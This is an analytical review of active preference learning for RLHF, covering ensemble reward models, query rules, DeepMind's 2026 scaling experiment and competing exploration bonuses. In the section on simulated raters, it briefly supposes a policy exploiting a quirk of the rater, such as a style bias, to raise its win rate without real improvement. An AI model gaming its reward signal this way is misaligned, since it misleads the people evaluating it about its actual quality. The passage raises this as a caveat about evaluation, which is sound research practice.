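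*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so learning a reward model can take thousands of them. Standard RLHF collects comparisons on whatever pairs the language model produces. With an ENN as the reward model, the program can instead search for pairs whose labels would be informative.

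### A reward model with an index

An ENN reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y, z) that depends on the index z. The usual Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to y′:

p(y over y′ | x, z) = e^r(x, y, z) / ( e^r(x, y, z) + e^r(x, y′, z) )

Suppose there are four answers and two equally likely indices. Answer A scores 2 under the first index and 0 under the second, B scores 0 and 2, and C and D score 1 under both.

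| Pair | Chance that the first answer wins, index 1 | Index 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.145 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages are all the same, as they were for the ambiguous and the unfamiliar drawing. A label for A and B would best show which index is right, so a program designed to gather information should choose that pair.

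The language model writes a limited number of candidate texts and the program picks two of them, because no program can search every possible text for the best pair.

### First experiments with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several ways of picking the pair. Their reward model was an ensemble of ten heads on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that they left unchanged. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units. The researchers pulled each head towards its own random starting weights instead of adding separate prior functions.

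For every prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates. The program then used one of four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model without an index and favours high scores.
- Infomax takes the pair whose choice probability has the greatest variance across 30 sampled indices.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one index and takes the best answer under it, then draws further indices until one of them has a different favourite.

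A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human raters. Its choices were quite random, matching only about 62% of the time when it was given the same pair twice, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

To measure progress, the researchers used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers and counted how often the simulated rater preferred that answer to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive queries with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor.

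The ENN and the ordinary reward model predicted single choices about equally well, but the ENN was much better at joint predictions on dyadic batches, the same pattern as on images. Larger ensembles improved double Thompson sampling only up to about ten heads.

All the win rates eventually levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, but the fixed language model also limited them, since the program could only choose among answers that Gemini Nano wrote.

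### Updating the language model as well

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed that limit by updating the policy after every batch of labels. Its program, SEA, learned to summarise Reddit posts. SEA used 20 heads on a frozen network of 0.4 billion parameters, and policies from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each of up to 50,000 queries, the current policy wrote 20 candidates, and a separate reward model with eight billion parameters acted as the rater.

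SEA updates the policy with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without using a reward model. The ENN chooses the pairs and also labels about 30% of the training pairs, using a randomly drawn head each time.

SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as a program that updated just as often but chose its pairs passively. This comparison isolates the benefit of the ENN better than a comparison with offline training would. In further tests with the smallest policy, using the heads to choose pairs improved results, and training on labels generated by the heads improved them further. A version with a fixed policy, similar to the Gemini Nano experiments, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

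Liu and colleagues also distinguish two uses of RLHF. With paid raters, only the final model matters, so the program can show them bad answers. When a chatbot asks its users to compare two answers, both should be good. The best rule differed between the two uses.

| Rule | Answers shown while learning | Improvement of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Slowest |
| Greatest variance over all pairs | Worst | Faster |
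| Best answer under one index, paired with the answer whose comparison is most uncertain | In between | Fastest |

Selecting only for information thus improved the policy more than double Thompson sampling did, the reverse of the result with Gemini Nano. A likely reason is that an improving policy soon stops producing poor answers, so selecting only for information wastes fewer labels on them.

### The 2026 experiment

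*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report of March 2026, combines continual updates with a larger ENN. Both the policy and the reward model start from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the reward model, index 0 selects an ordinary head that provides the point estimate. Each index from 1 to 100 selects its own pair of networks, and the model adds their outputs. One network in each pair is a fixed prior with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other is trained and has two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

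The program works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, sampling each token from the five likeliest.
2. The ENN computes the choice probability for each of the 120 possible pairs under all 100 indices.
3. The program sends the pair with the greatest variance to the simulated rater.
4. The ordinary head and the large network beneath it learn from the choices. Each of the 100 trained heads then learns from the same choices, with the large network held fixed.
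5. The policy learns from the pairs it asked about, from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same prompts, and from similar pairs for 64 new prompts that need no labels.

In the last step, the policy's training signal for an answer is

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other. Without the nudge, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2. With a nudge of 0.02, they are 0.22 and −0.18, so training encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one. A second term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

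Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave weaker results.

The paper does not explain why the nudge works. If the program sampled answers from the policy's full distribution, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average. But it samples only from the five most likely tokens, so the nudge tends to raise their combined probability and lower that of all other tokens. This may stop the policy from drifting into unlikely text.

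### An ensemble of heads, and its size

This reward model is an ENN, but it is an ensemble with prior functions rather than an epinet with a Gaussian index, and it can represent only 100 different reward functions. That is probably enough for its query rule. If the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, 100 heads estimate a variance to within about 14%, compared with about 47% for ten heads. The difference matters because the rule picks the largest of 120 estimated variances, which favours pairs whose variance has been overestimated.

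The paper describes no resampling or added noise for the heads, so their disagreement must come from the prior networks and the random starting weights. In linear models, this understates the uncertainty due to noisy labels. The same may happen here, because the simulated rater's choices are random. A query rule can still work if the heads' disagreement ranks the pairs roughly correctly.

The heads' size can be estimated from the stated layer widths. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the nine-billion-parameter model has 9.24 billion parameters and represents each token by 3,584 numbers. If every head takes all of these numbers as input, the parameter counts are as follows.

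| Part | Parameters each | Parameters for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 4.72 million | 472 million |
| Prior network | 0.98 million | 98 million |
| Both | 5.71 million | 571 million |

The total is about 6.2% of the Gemma model, but the paper reports an increase of "well under 5%". The trained heads alone would exceed 5%. Each head would need fewer than about 2,700 inputs to stay below 5%, so the heads may use a compressed version of the embedding that the paper does not mention.

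The discrepancy hardly affects the practical case for the method. The large network needs about 830 billion multiplications to process a 100-token answer, while the 200 heads need about 0.6 billion if they are applied once, at the end of the answer. The sixteen candidates per prompt require far more computation than the heads, because the policy must generate all of them and the reward model must process them. The method therefore uses more computation to reduce the number of labels needed.

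### From a measured tenfold gain to a projected thousandfold one

The DeepMind team compared four programs on 200,000 training prompts.

| Program | Which model writes the answers | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two of sixteen at random |
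| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Greatest variance among sixteen |

Each policy's score was how often the simulated rater preferred its answers to the original model's on 1,000 other prompts. The information-directed program scored as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline training did with 200,000.

The paper also projects that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000. To get this figure, the team fitted the curve

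w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of both programs, where n is the number of labels and each program has its own a and b. On these curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed labels grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. The round figures in the paper imply a ratio of about 2.2, since 50 times as many labels for one program correspond to 5,000 times as many for the other.

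A modest error in this ratio would greatly change the projection. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give about a 230-fold gain at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 would give about a 5,200-fold gain. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as the team collected.

The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but they levelled off in the Gemini Nano experiments. If the information-directed program levels off first, the gain will stop growing. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline labels will match the other program, and the gain will have no finite value. The measured tenfold gain is therefore a much better guide to the method than the thousandfold one. An independent newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*,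 also finds the simulator result solid but treats the larger figure with caution.

### What online updating gains and what uncertainty adds

The tenfold gain is not all due to the ENN, because the offline program, unlike the information-directed one, collects labels only on answers from the original model and lacks the nudge.

The online program is the right comparison for judging the ENN because it updates as often as the information-directed program, generates as many answers and also uses the nudge, but chooses pairs at random. It did much better than offline training, and the information-directed program did better still. Online training and the information-directed choice of pairs therefore both contribute, though the paper shows the size of each contribution only in graphs. The two programs also differ in the shape of the ordinary head, but the team found that changing it did not help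 the other programs. Liu and colleagues give a clearer figure for active exploration alone, a two- to fivefold saving over passive online training, but on a much narrower task.

The periodic program is closer to common practice than the offline one, but it provides little evidence about the main result. It does not change the model that writes the answers until after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it has collected the same kind of data as offline training.

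It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain requires learned uncertainty. The paper illustrates its query rule with high-variance and low-variance pairs of answers, which the team produced with the ENN's initial parameters, before it had seen any labels. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the low-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the high-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is obviously more useful to ask about, but the random heads were only detecting that its two answers differed in content.

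A simpler rule, such as choosing the two answers whose embeddings are furthest apart, could do that too. But it would keep selecting pairs with the same kinds of difference after the reward model had learned to predict preferences between them, while a good ENN's variance for those pairs would fall. The paper does not compare the two methods, so it does not show how much this matters.

The information-directed program uses the infomax rule from 2024, which, unlike the original form of information-directed sampling, does not weigh information against lost reward. This is reasonable with paid raters, because a bad answer does them no harm, but it would be a poor choice for a chatbot's users. Even with paid raters, there may be room for improvement, since the rule that did best for Liu and colleagues also took quality into account.

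### Simulated raters and missing details

The simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It is much larger than the Gemma models, so its preferences are hard for them to imitate exactly. In other respects it is easier to learn from than people are, because it has one fixed set of preferences and its random choices follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learning program assumes.

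Real raters disagree in ways that such a formula may not capture, and a program that looks for disputed pairs may often encounter these disagreements. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose which rater to ask as well as what to ask.

The simulator also scores the finished policies. If a policy learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, such as a bias toward a certain style, its win rate would rise even though people might not like its answers any better. This could affect all four programs, but the one that learns the simulated preferences fastest would benefit most.

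In a small check, Liu and colleagues replaced their rater with the language model GPT-4o-mini. The results became noisier, but SEA still learned fastest and reached the best final performance. This is mild evidence that its advantage does not depend on one kind of simulator.

Other groups cannot easily repeat the DeepMind experiment. The prompts come from an internal collection, and the paper says it does not aim "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". For example, it gives no value for the nudge. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published replication and no test of the full method with human raters.

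### A test by another group

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested similar query rules at ETH Zurich and got a very different result. Their ENN was again an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote candidate responses, a rule picked two responses, and a large language model judged which was better. They then used the finished data set to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

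They evaluated the language model on four public benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness) and the reward model on a fifth. None of these tests used the judge that had labelled the data. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Rule for picking the pair | Uses the ENN | Language model | Reward model |
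|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the choice | Yes | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Yes | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best answer under one index, worst under another | Yes | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | Yes | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | No | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | No | 0.137 | 0.100 |

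For the language model, both rules that DeepMind had favoured did worse than random choice. For the reward model, seeking uncertainty did slightly better than random choice, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant.

The successful rules all selected pairs whose answers differed greatly in quality. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two good answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with their two new rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

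This contradicts the DeepMind result less directly than it seems to. DPO trains the language model on exactly the pairs that were labelled. In the DeepMind program, the labels mainly improve the reward model, which then picks high- and low-scoring answers for training the policy, so the policy learns from other pairs. The ETH candidates also came from a fixed pool of models, whereas DeepMind's came from a policy that kept improving. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better when either of two alternatives replaced DPO, although both selection methods needed large data sets.

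The result still shows that a query rule can be good for one training method and bad for another. It also raises doubt about what the ENN contributed. The last rule in the table always prefers the large Qwen model's answer, so it needs neither uncertainty estimates nor labels, yet it was the best rule for DPO, though by far the worst for the reward model. The comparison leaves out the most informative rule, which would pick the best and worst answers according to an ordinary reward model without an index.

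### Exploration without an ensemble

Exploration bonuses change the training objective, without using heads, so that the policy is more likely to write unusual answers for raters to judge. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, consider ENNs and similar methods generally too computationally demanding for large language models and propose a bonus of this kind. The estimate above suggests that their objection is weak for small heads on a shared network, but a bonus is certainly simpler to add.

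Their paper first identifies a flaw in the theory behind earlier bonuses, which encourage the reward model to be optimistic. RLHF normally penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Li and colleagues prove that under this penalty the optimistic bonus has no effect on the policy. The reward model can obtain the bonus by raising the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Under some other penalties, the bonus even favours answers that the reference model already writes often. The earlier methods could still work in practice because their programs used approximations that departed from the theory.

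The new bonus depends directly on the policy's probabilities and requires no additional sampling. In its simplest form, it lowers the probability that the policy gives to answers sampled from the reference model, which leaves more probability for rarer answers. The researchers apply it only to answers that lost their comparison, so that it does not make preferred answers less likely.

The experiment tested three versions over three rounds of training, with a reward model as the rater. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against its starting model. All of these results use the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

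| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM (earlier bonus) | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO (earlier bonus) | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO (earlier bonus) | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| New bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

These gains are small. The bonus helped more on mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. On three sets of test problems, the average chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 57% to between 62% and 63%. The larger benefit on hard problems makes sense, because with passive exploration a model can hardly learn from right answers that it almost never writes. Choosing among sixteen candidates with an ENN has the same weakness if none of the sixteen is right.

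But the reward model is not necessarily uncertain about a rare answer. It may already predict reliably that a certain kind of rare answer is bad, and it may be uncertain about two common ones. Unlike a bonus based on the policy's probabilities, an ENN can in principle distinguish these cases.

The available comparison between the two approaches favours the ENN. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, XPO gave a small improvement over passive online training with the one-billion-parameter policy and none with the larger ones, while SEA improved all three. But SEA was their own method, and they ran the experiments before the newer bonus existed. Nobody seems to have compared that bonus with an ENN reward model on the same task.

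Other researchers keep the uncertainty estimate but replace the ensemble. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces PreferenceEKF, which trains a Bayesian neural network as the reward model. It matched or beat four common Bayesian methods in label efficiency and the reliability of its probabilities, though on simulated control tasks rather than language.

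Statisticians treat the problem as experimental design, choosing the comparisons that should make the estimated rewards most accurate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) claims the first guarantee for this problem in which the number of labels depends on how hard the particular preferences are to learn. The ENN query rules used on language models have no such guarantee. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that design methods often rely on local approximations of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.
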